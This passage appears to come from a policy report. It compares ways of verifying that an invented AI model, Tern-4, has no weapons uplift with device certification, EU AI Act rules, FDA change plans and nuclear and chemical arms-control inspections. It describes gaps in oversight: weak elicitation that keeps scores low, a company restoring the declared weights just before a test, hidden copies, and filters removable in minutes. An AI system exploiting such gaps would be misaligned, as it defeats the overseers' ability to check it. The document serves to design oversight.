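The certificate doesn't cover changed versions of the product. For a minor change, the developer can submit an analysis of its security impact, and the certifying body extends the certificate without a full evaluation. A major change needs a re-evaluation, which builds on the earlier work where possible. Some certifying bodies also reassess unchanged products against newer attacks, which is the closest match to running the latest scaffold on the stored March version of Tern-4.

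Outside researchers do much of the surveillance by finding and publishing flaws. Once a flaw is published, customers may have to choose between a certified version that has the flaw and a patched version that isn't certified yet. Tern-4's users would face the same choice if a safety fix suspended the finding until testers had finished checking the fix. If a fix only restricted the model, a sensible rule would let the company release it at once and require the test afterwards.

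A newer EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, takes a similar approach to hardware and software in general. According to Prighter's *Recital 41*, a substantial modification or a new intended purpose calls for a fresh compliance check and, where applicable, a new conformity assessment. A manufacturer that used an outside assessor should notify it of any change that might be substantial, rather than settle doubtful cases alone.

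### The EU AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act applies the device model to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are parts of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are systems for listed uses, such as recruitment or biometric identification (Annex III). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the relevant articles.

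Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, and allows extensions after a re-assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The Omnibus did not change these rules. Few Annex III systems will have a certificate, however, because providers assess most of them internally, and only the biometric ones may need a notified body.

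Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A recital reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial.

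Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A similar duty for weapons findings would help with the earlier case of two models that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the section on certificates, but there is little to certify until the requirements apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. The original Act had set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to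 apply come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Some providers may therefore leave old systems unchanged for as long as they can.

None of these articles covers a general-purpose model such as Tern-4 in its own right. A separate chapter covers such models and requires developers to keep their documentation and evaluation results up to date. The Code's six-month updates fall under that chapter. No notified body certifies the model. A recruitment tool built on Tern-4 could be high-risk, but its assessment would be about recruitment and would probably not check whether the model had gained an ability to help with weapons.

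A new provision in the Omnibus would suit a no-uplift finding better than the certificate rules do. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If it closes a case because the developer made binding commitments, it can reopen the case when the facts change materially, when the developer breaks its commitments, or when the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Those grounds cover findings that are out of date or were wrong because the company supplied bad information. They might not cover an honest mistake in the testing method.

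### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for products that change constantly. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer generally needs a new application for each significant modification to a cleared device. The exception is modifications covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

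A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Take invented software that detects strokes on brain scans:

1. In its first application, the manufacturer says that it expects to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner.
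2. It describes which images it will use, how it will retrain the software, and how it will test the result. The new version must catch at least 90 per cent of strokes on scans it has never seen, with no more than 10 per cent false alarms.
3. It sets out the benefits and risks of the change, including its effect in combination with other planned changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorises both.
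5. A year later the manufacturer retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, it goes on sale without another application, and the manufacturer keeps the records.
6. If it fails, the manufacturer doesn't release it. A significant change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours, needs a new application.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, thinks such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. The plans also let the regulator argue about the pass mark before the manufacturer knows the result, so neither side can change it afterwards.

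### A change plan for Tern-4

Testers could write a similar plan for Tern-4 and attach it to the June finding. It would allow some updates without a new test.

| Planned update | Limit set in advance | Approve in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Inspector receives its hash; it scores no higher and refuses no less than the March version | Yes |
| Longer running time | Token budget stays below the largest one the testers used | Yes |
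| New built-in tool | Testers already tried this tool or a stronger one | Yes |
| Retrained filter | A red team needs at least as long to get past it | Yes, for a safeguard finding |
| Fine-tuning for Spanish | Score stays within 5 points of the March version | Perhaps |
| Large new training run in science or programming | No limit that a quick test could check | No |

As the second and third rows show, a company whose testers use 50 million tokens and a wide set of tools in June can later raise the public limit from 2 million to 40 million without a new test. A company that tested only the product as first sold would need approval for every increase.

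The bottom two rows are difficult because the stroke software has to score at or above a pass mark, while Tern-4 has to score at or below a ceiling. The software's manufacturer will try hard to show that it passes, but a company can get a score under the ceiling by testing badly. A plan for Tern-4 would therefore have to specify the elicitation effort as well as the score, and somebody other than the company should probably run the test.

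Showing that a score hasn't risen also takes a lot of data. Suppose the March version solves 30 per cent of a suite of cyber tasks and the plan allows a rise of up to 5 points. If the fine-tuned version is no better, testers need about 1,040 attempts with each version for an 80 per cent chance of showing that any rise is below 5 points (one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, with independent attempts). With 200 attempts each, an equally capable version would pass only about three times in ten. Running the same tasks on both versions would somewhat reduce the number of attempts needed.

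Medical software also has a fixed purpose. Retraining a stroke detector on images from new scanners will not teach it chemistry, so the FDA can list what might go wrong. Training Tern-4 to program better might also improve its ability to plan long projects, which the tests chosen in June may not measure.

The plan could limit the training instead of the result, for example by capping the computing power used or by keeping certain biology papers out of the data. A cap on computing power would be weak protection, because large gains can take little of it, as Davidson and colleagues found. Excluding data looks more promising for limiting a model's knowledge than its general skill, and an inspector would need to see the training data to check that the papers were left out.

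### When the harm leaves no trace

Post-market surveillance of medical devices and aircraft depends on failures being visible. Users complain about a faulty pump, and a crash is hard to hide. Somebody who uses Tern-4 to plan an attack has no reason to complain about it, and the planning may take years or never lead to an attack. The company might not learn that its model was dangerous until after a catastrophe.

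Years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. If a dangerous model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of five years without an attack is 99.5 per cent with a harmless model and 95.1 per cent with the dangerous one. A government that cited five such years as proof of compliance would be offering almost no evidence, even though the dangerous model makes an attack ten times as likely each year.

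Reporting rules that depend on cause are also a poor fit. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the invented example used earlier, attackers succeed 10 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, 18 per cent with the best rival models and 20 per cent with Tern-4. If Tern-4 never hinders anybody, half of the successful attackers who used it would have failed with 2021 tools, but only one in ten would have failed with the best rival models. After a real attack, a company that compared itself with its rivals could plausibly say that its model had probably made no difference. A weapons rule should require a report whenever an attacker used the model, and leave the question of cause for later.

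Article 73 has another rule worth copying. Until it tells the authorities, a provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A company that discovers misuse of Tern-4 should change the model or its filters within hours, so it would have to save the old version and its settings first.

Misuse reports are the nearest equivalent to complaints. They can include accounts the company closed for seeking weapons help, jailbreaks researchers reported, and police cases in which a suspect used a chatbot. As with device injuries, the counts need context. If the company closes 40 accounts in June among 10 million users and 80 in December among 30 million, the rate has fallen from 4 to about 2.7 per million. That might mean that fewer people are trying, or that they have learned to hide. A better filter could also raise the count even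 if nothing else changed. The reports are most useful for their individual cases, since a single transcript in which Tern-4 gave real help could cast doubt on the June finding.

In public health, a few chosen clinics carefully report every case of a disease so that officials can spot a change early. Sentinel tests for Tern-4 could work in a similar way, without depending on anybody getting caught. Testers could choose a small set of hard but harmless tasks and repeat them every month on both the public product and the stored March version. Results from the public product would show changes to the weights, tools or filters, much as SecureBio's monthly prompts show changes in refusals. Results from the stored version would show the effect of new scaffolds alone.

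The tasks have to stay secret, and testers should replace some of them regularly, because a company might train on them by accident or on purpose. False alarms also add up. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Keeping the yearly chance at 5 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 per cent per test, and a stricter test is more likely to miss a small gain. Tolerating false alarms would be reasonable if an alarm leads only to a full re-test and does not suspend the finding.

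If the company publishes Tern-4's weights, it will no longer see most misuse, but testers can still run the sentinel tasks. They could use a bad result to warn laboratories, DNA suppliers and network defenders that people with ordinary skills may now be able to do more than the June finding indicated.

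## Routine inspections and notified changes in arms control

Medical and aviation regulators can take a product off the market, but arms-control inspectors have no such power over a government and must allow for the chance that it is hiding a violation. In ordinary years they rely on scheduled visits, seals and cameras between visits, and the state's duty to report changes. Inspections prompted by suspicion follow separate rules.

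### How quickly inspectors need to notice

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The IAEA bases the frequency of these checks on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into components of a nuclear weapon.

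According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's glossary assumes that the state already has every facility it would need to convert the material in secret, has tested the process (for example on harmless substitutes), and has built and tested the rest of the device. Only converting the material remains, so inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time that conversion takes.

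| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each goal applies to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kg of uranium-235. The goals are performance targets, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The first row shows that a monthly check could come too late for metal. The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no undeclared material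 or activities, presumably because that state would first have to build secret facilities.

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to conversion time is the time a company or state would need to make the cleared system dangerous.

| What separates the cleared system from a dangerous one | Time to remove it | Checks that would give warning |
|---|---|---|
| A large new training run | Months | A test every few months |
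| Light further training | Hours to days | Constant checks on which weights are in use |
| A filter on the company's servers | Minutes | Constant checks on the filter |
| Nothing, because the weights are public | None | None |

Periodic tests can work for Tern-4, much as yearly checks do for natural uranium, if the model is far below the danger threshold. But no schedule of inspections is frequent enough if the model is dangerous and only a filter blocks its harmful output.

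Once a model's filter is removed, using its help could take months for a biological weapon and perhaps hours for a cyberattack, so there would be more time for a treaty response to the biological weapon. But nobody can take back advice a model has already given, whereas inspectors may recover diverted uranium before it becomes a bomb.

### What the yearly conclusion asserts

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, based on its inspections, the state's reports and other information. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the state's nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they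 had declared.

The IAEA's conclusions are even narrower for some other states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency vouched only for the items under safeguards. For the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, it vouched only for material in selected facilities, and their agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards.

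Even the strongest conclusion covers a year that has already ended and does not predict what the state will do next. A state can receive it while holding enough enriched uranium for several bombs, provided inspectors can account for all of it.

A finding about Tern-4 resembles the weaker conclusion, because it covers one declared model. A government would need something like the stronger conclusion, covering every model in its territory, to show that it complied with a ban on weapons assistance. The IAEA can look for hidden nuclear work by testing dust for traces of enriched uranium and by studying satellite images. A hidden copy of a model leaves no such traces, and it can run in a data centre that looks like any other.

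Exemptions for states with very little nuclear material also weaken the IAEA's conclusions. These states can sign a protocol that suspends most checks. Under its original version, they don't have to send the IAEA a first inventory, and inspectors have no right to verify anything in those states. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a sound conclusion about them. An AI treaty that exempted countries without large developers would have a similar weakness, and it would be worse because anyone in those countries can download an open-weight model.

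### Seals, cameras and a balance sheet

After inspectors measure a drum of uranium, they close it with a seal so that they don't have to measure it again every month. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the drum, though it does not stop them. Cameras record the storeroom between visits. As long as the seal is intact and the recordings show no tampering, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge and the earlier measurement remains valid. If the seal is broken or the camera fails, they have to measure the drum again.

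The IAEA also keeps accounts of uranium. Any uranium that enters a plant must leave it, stay there or end up as waste, so a missing kilogram creates a discrepancy in the accounts even if nobody saw it removed.

A hash can serve as a seal on Tern-4's weights, but neither the hash nor an inventory check would reveal that a thief had copied the file, because the original stays in place unchanged.

Computing time is easier to count than copies. Suppose Tern-4's company has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and training Tern-4 took 20 million. A secret training run of that size would occupy every chip for almost three months, and inspectors who compared the company's records with its electricity use would probably notice. Light further training of Tern-4 might need 0.5 per cent as much, or 100,000 chip-hours. If the records are accurate to within 5 per cent,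 or 360,000 chip-hours a month, that run would fall within the margin of error. Such checks could therefore support a claim that the company has trained no new large model, but not a claim that Tern-4 is unchanged.

### When a state must report a new plant

Inspectors can only seal what they know about, so states must tell the IAEA about new nuclear facilities. Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, the technical annexes to each safeguards agreement, sets the deadline for sending the agency a new facility's design. The original deadline was "normally not later than 180 days before" the facility first received nuclear material, so a state could build a plant for years and still report it on time. In the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA adopted a modified version. A state must now report a facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorises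 construction, whichever comes first, and send more detail as the design develops.

Iran accepted the modified version of the code in 2003. In 2007 it announced that it was going back to the original, saying its parliament had not ratified the change. It later applied the modified version again, then stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop the code alone, because Article 39 of its safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree to any change in the subsidiary arrangements. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, states that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified code.

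In 2023 Iranian officials announced sites for new reactors and spoke of digging foundations for one, but the IAEA had received no early design information for any of them. The consequences were more serious at Isfahan. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant there. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. If Iran had followed the modified code, inspectors should have had some design information, and perhaps a visit, before the war.

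By analogy with the two versions, an AI company could report a new model either some months before release or when it decides to start a large training run. As in the nuclear case, the second date is better because it gives inspectors time to prepare a test before the model exists.

Inspectors can learn much more from a plant's design, however, than they could from a training plan. They can estimate a plant's output from the number and type of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Nobody can predict a model's skill at chemistry from its planned chip-hours, and OpenAI became alarmed about Astra only because of tests during development. An AI notice would therefore need a second stage, due when tests during training first show a dangerous skill.

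Most changes to a released model also take less time than any reasonable notice period. If Tern-4's company had to wait 180 days before changing a filter, it would have to leave a published jailbreak unfixed for that long.

### Iran and the price of a gap

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The total was 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. By my arithmetic, the 60 per cent material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

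By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month and that verification was overdue. It has not seen the material since, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17 monthly checks.

Rebuilding the record would take at least four steps:

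1. Iran sends a special report on its enriched uranium and on the state of the bombed plants.
2. It sends updated designs for those plants.
3. The two sides agree on how inspectors can enter and work in damaged buildings.
4. Inspectors measure what is there and compare it with the estimate of June 2025.

In September 2025 Iran signed an agreement in Cairo that covered much of this and promised the report. It declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution demanding more information. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) describes some progress at undamaged sites. By then inspectors had visited all of these at least once since the attacks, except a power station in early construction, but they had visited none of the damaged sites. Satellite pictures showed vehicles moving regularly around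 the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell from them what the vehicles were doing.

The next day, 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. In June the inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's report of 13 November, describes a US-Iranian memorandum signed on 17 June. The memorandum included a plan to dilute the enriched uranium in place under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, President Trump declared it over. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

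*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes the November report as saying that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Tabnak's introduction correctly notes that this does not prove a diversion. An AI agreement would need separate terms for a lapsed conclusion and a finding of guilt, because otherwise a government whose conclusion had only expired would appear guilty.

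Iran blames the gap on the attacks. Its mission in Vienna argues, in a note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. The IAEA replies that nothing allows Iran to suspend the agreement. The inspectors' technical readiness has not been enough to restore access. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that no technical reason prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

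Access would not fully restore the record either. Suppose Iran let inspectors in tomorrow, showed them 390 kg of the 60 per cent uranium and said the other 51 kg was lost under rubble. About 42 kg contains one significant quantity, so inspectors would have to dig for the missing material or accept that Iran might have hidden enough for a bomb. The record of centrifuges is harder to restore. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them since February 2021, and counting the machines in known plants would not show how many others Iran had built.

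A lapsed baseline for Tern-4 would be easier to rebuild in one way. If the company has kept the March version, testers can run it again within weeks, without having to clear rubble first. But if inspectors lose access from July to September, in October they can test only what the company is serving then and confirm that the hash matches. Without trustworthy logs, they cannot tell whether the company served a stronger model in August. They also cannot tell whether somebody copied the weights. Finding missing uranium would settle where it went, but finding one illicit copy of Tern-4 would not show that it was the only one.

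### More inspections for more dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry with too many plants to inspect equally. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants within limits set by the treaty's Verification Annex.

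| Category | Routine inspections apply to | Limit on routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use | Declared facilities, which may make only small amounts | No fixed number; frequency depends on risk |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with some industrial uses | Sites above 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 2 a year per site, up to 96 hours each |
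| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Sites making over 200 tonnes a year | 2 a year per site, up to 24 hours each, within a national cap |
| Other organic chemicals | Most sites making over 200 tonnes a year | As for Schedule 3 |

The national cap for the bottom two rows is three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 400 such sites would therefore receive at most 20 inspections a year, and the average time between visits to a site would be at least 20 years. That may be acceptable for a paint factory, because inspectors there are mainly concerned with whether somebody could convert the plant, and the owner does not know when they will come.

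Notice periods also differ by schedule. A state has to announce planned changes to a declared Schedule 1 facility 180 days ahead, but it needs to give only five days' notice when a Schedule 2 plant adds an activity that was not in its yearly declaration.

An AI agreement could copy this grading. A model that is dangerous without its safeguards would get constant monitoring and the longest notice periods for changes that might weaken those safeguards. A strong model with a large safety margin might get two full tests a year, and small models an occasional random test. For Tern-4, the company could report a large training run as soon as it decides to do one, a new built-in tool five days before adding it, and a stricter filter after adding it.

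The Chemical Weapons Convention's method of sorting chemicals into lists would work less well for AI models. A chemical correctly listed in 1997 is still correctly listed because its properties don't change, but a new scaffold can move an unchanged model into a higher category. Even the chemical lists have been slow to change. The parties first added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, the year after attackers used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Categories for AI models would have to depend on test results, and somebody would have to update them every few months without waiting for a conference of the parties.

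Quantity is also a poor guide to which AI companies need inspection. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can ignore a laboratory with a few grams of a Schedule 3 chemical because that is too little to fight a war with. But a single copy of a model can answer thousands of people, so a small company that serves a dangerous model would need as much attention as a large one.

### Quotas and data exchange under New START

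New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead. The two sides exchanged full lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers every six months and had to notify each other of most changes within five days. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Once the inspectors had named a missile base, the host had to stop moving missiles and launchers there. The inspectors then chose one missile and compared its warhead count with the declared number. Checking one missile at a time could still reveal violations because the host didn't know which one the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried too many warheads,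 ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

Every six months, governments could exchange lists of the AI models their companies serve, with a hash, test date and test result for each, and they could report any changes within five days. Inspectors would then choose a few models for a full re-test. At 18 tests a year, two governments could cover a list of 50 models in under three years without any company knowing whether its models would be tested next.

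This worked because missiles are large enough for satellites to check the list, and because the host cannot quickly change what is on one. Satellites can see a data centre but not which models run in it, so a government could leave a model off the list with much less risk of being caught. A company could also put the declared version of Tern-4 back on its servers in the minutes between an inspector choosing it and the test starting. To detect this, the inspector would need a record of the weights served before that choice, which would again require constant monitoring.

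Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Russia and the United States paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The last figures that both sides exchanged were for September 2022, when Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420.

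The two sides were left mainly with their own satellites and a 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches, which Russia had said in 2023 that it would keep. Satellite images can be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile. If an AI agreement ended in the same way, foreign governments could still question the public version of Tern-4 and compare its answers with old ones. They would have no access to a version without safeguards, the stored March weights or any model that the company did not sell.

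## Special and challenge inspections

Scheduled visits reveal little about violations at undeclared sites or violations that begin soon after the inspectors leave. Several weapons agreements therefore allow extra inspections in response to an event or a suspicion.

| Mechanism | Who may ask | Evidence needed | Who can stop it | Time allowed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | The state's information is "not adequate" | The state, by refusing | No fixed deadline | Two attempts since 1992 |
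| Short-notice access under the Additional Protocol | The IAEA | None on a declared nuclear site; a question or inconsistency at most other places | Nobody on a declared site; elsewhere the state can offer another way to settle the question | 24 hours' notice, or 2 during another inspection | Regular |
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | The information behind the suspicion | The OPCW's Executive Council, with 31 of 41 votes | 12 hours to stop it; access within about 5 days of notice | None |
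| On-site inspection, nuclear test ban | Any party | Monitoring data or lawfully obtained technical information | The treaty's Executive Council, unless 30 of 51 members vote in favour | 96 hours to vote; arrival within 6 days of the request | None; treaty not in force |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member | A report of possible chemical or biological attack | The Secretary-General; the state that controls the site | No binding deadline | Several investigations up to 1992, then Syria in 2013 |

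### What each mechanism allows

Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, an inspection is special if it goes beyond the routine number of visits, or if it involves places or information that routine inspectors can't see. The agency must first consult the state and get its agreement. Arbitrators can settle a dispute, but the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can call for immediate action if it considers the access essential and urgent. The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Some states objected to "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), and there was unease about the agency using other countries' intelligence.

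Sources disagree on the number of special inspections. Heinonen (2010), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, counts two attempts in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, one in Romania in 1992 and one in North Korea in 1993. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported in January 1992 that the agency had already made about half a dozen in 20 years. Those may have been extra visits to declared plants, because the IAEA described the North Korean request as the first for an undeclared site. In Romania, the IAEA was asked to look into experiments from the Ceaușescu years after his regime had fallen, so the government had little reason to resist.

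The Additional Protocol gives inspectors an easier route. Its model text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets them visit any place on a declared nuclear site without evidence of wrongdoing. They can also name any other location in the country and take samples there to settle a question about the state's declarations. They must give their reasons in writing and, unless delay would defeat the purpose, let the state explain itself before they ask for access. The state can ask for managed access, which protects commercial or military secrets but must still let inspectors do their job. The IAEA reported that such visits in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran.

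A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can go anywhere in a party's territory, and the accused state can't refuse it. The Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of all its members vote, within 12 hours of the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. It can negotiate over what they see, but must let them into the disputed area within 108 hours of their arrival.

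The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the chemical convention's voting rule, under which 11 abstentions are enough to let an inspection go ahead. The treaty's worldwide sensors monitor for explosions, but a signal doesn't trigger an inspection by itself. A state has to request one, and at least 30 of the Council's 51 members have to vote for it, so 22 abstentions are enough to block it. Travel should not cause much delay after approval, because the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each party to designate points of entry from which a team can reach any inspection area within 24 hours. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The list, which the Department of Justice Canada reproduces, includes the United States, which has never ratified the treaty, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

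The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the UN Secretary-General's mechanism is the main way to investigate an alleged biological attack. Any UN member can report an attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts without a vote in the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto the investigation. The experts still need to be let into the country. Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, but the team did not reach Damascus until August because the two sides argued over which attacks it could look at.

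### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

The North Korean case is the only time the IAEA has tried to force a special inspection on an unwilling state. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, described the case to the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May the country declared a small amount of plutonium from a single processing run in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the leftover waste. The two did not match, and the analysis suggested several runs. Some plutonium seemed to be missing from the declaration, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether it was grams or kilograms.

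The IAEA then looked for more waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Another country supplied satellite pictures of two suspicious sites. Two IAEA officials had visited one of them, a building, in September. Their hosts said it had one storey, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, somebody was covering what looked like a waste store with earth and planting trees on top. The officials had also visited a third site in September, but the agency dropped it because they were convinced it wasn't nuclear.

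1. **30 November to 1 December 1992.** Blix asked for an informal visit to the two sites, which he thought would be less dramatic than a special inspection. North Korea did not refuse, but no permission followed.
2. **9 February 1993.** After another mission and nearly two weeks of talks had failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection. He named the two sites and listed the inconsistencies.
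3. **15 February.** North Korea offered more talks and said that the sites were military.
4. **25 February.** The Board saw the satellite pictures in a closed meeting and called on North Korea urgently to give access.
5. **12 March.** North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
6. **1 April.** The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.
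7. **11 May.** The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.
8. **11 June.** North Korea suspended its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect.

The IAEA informally asked for access to the two sites 71 days before it made the formal request. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal 31 days after the formal request, and inspectors never got into either site.

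The dispute also damaged ordinary verification. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), North Korea at first agreed to let inspectors in that August only to change the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment, and they left with part of their work undone. In March 1994 North Korea kept inspectors from fully checking one of its seven declared facilities, and they could not conclude that it had diverted nothing since February 1993, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1994). Two months later North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor before inspectors could set aside the rods that might have revealed its history. In 2003 Blix's successor said the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" for ten years, in a statement published by the Acronym Institute (2003). North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

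Within 51 days, the IAEA's request turned a dispute over laboratory samples into a formal finding that North Korea had broken its agreement. That finding would have been difficult to reach if the agency had kept asking informally, but it did not get inspectors access.

### Why nobody asks

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although the negotiators expected such inspections to work alongside routine ones. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, but it never asked for one there.

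A government that requests an inspection publicly accuses another of breaking a treaty, and the two usually have other business to protect. International organisations face similar pressure. In the early 1990s, the IAEA's Board decided that special inspections should happen on "rare occasions only". Heinonen complains that some people took this to mean never. He thinks the agency should use special inspections whenever cooperation reaches an impasse, as he believed it had in Syria by 2010.

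States also fear that an inspection will find nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a plant is making chemical weapons, and that inspectors would find proof 60 per cent of the time if it were. A clean report should lower the government's estimate only to about 29 per cent, but the accused state will present the report as proof of innocence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can also consider whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should pay some of the cost.

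A state that requests an inspection may face a request against its own laboratories in retaliation. The accused state may also threaten to leave the treaty, as North Korea did. Other members then have to decide whether the inspection is worth the risk of losing that state.

The evidence for an inspection request may come from a spy or a secret satellite. A government that shows a satellite photograph also reveals what its cameras can see, which helps the accused hide the next site better. If it withholds the photograph, it will have trouble persuading others that the request is serious.

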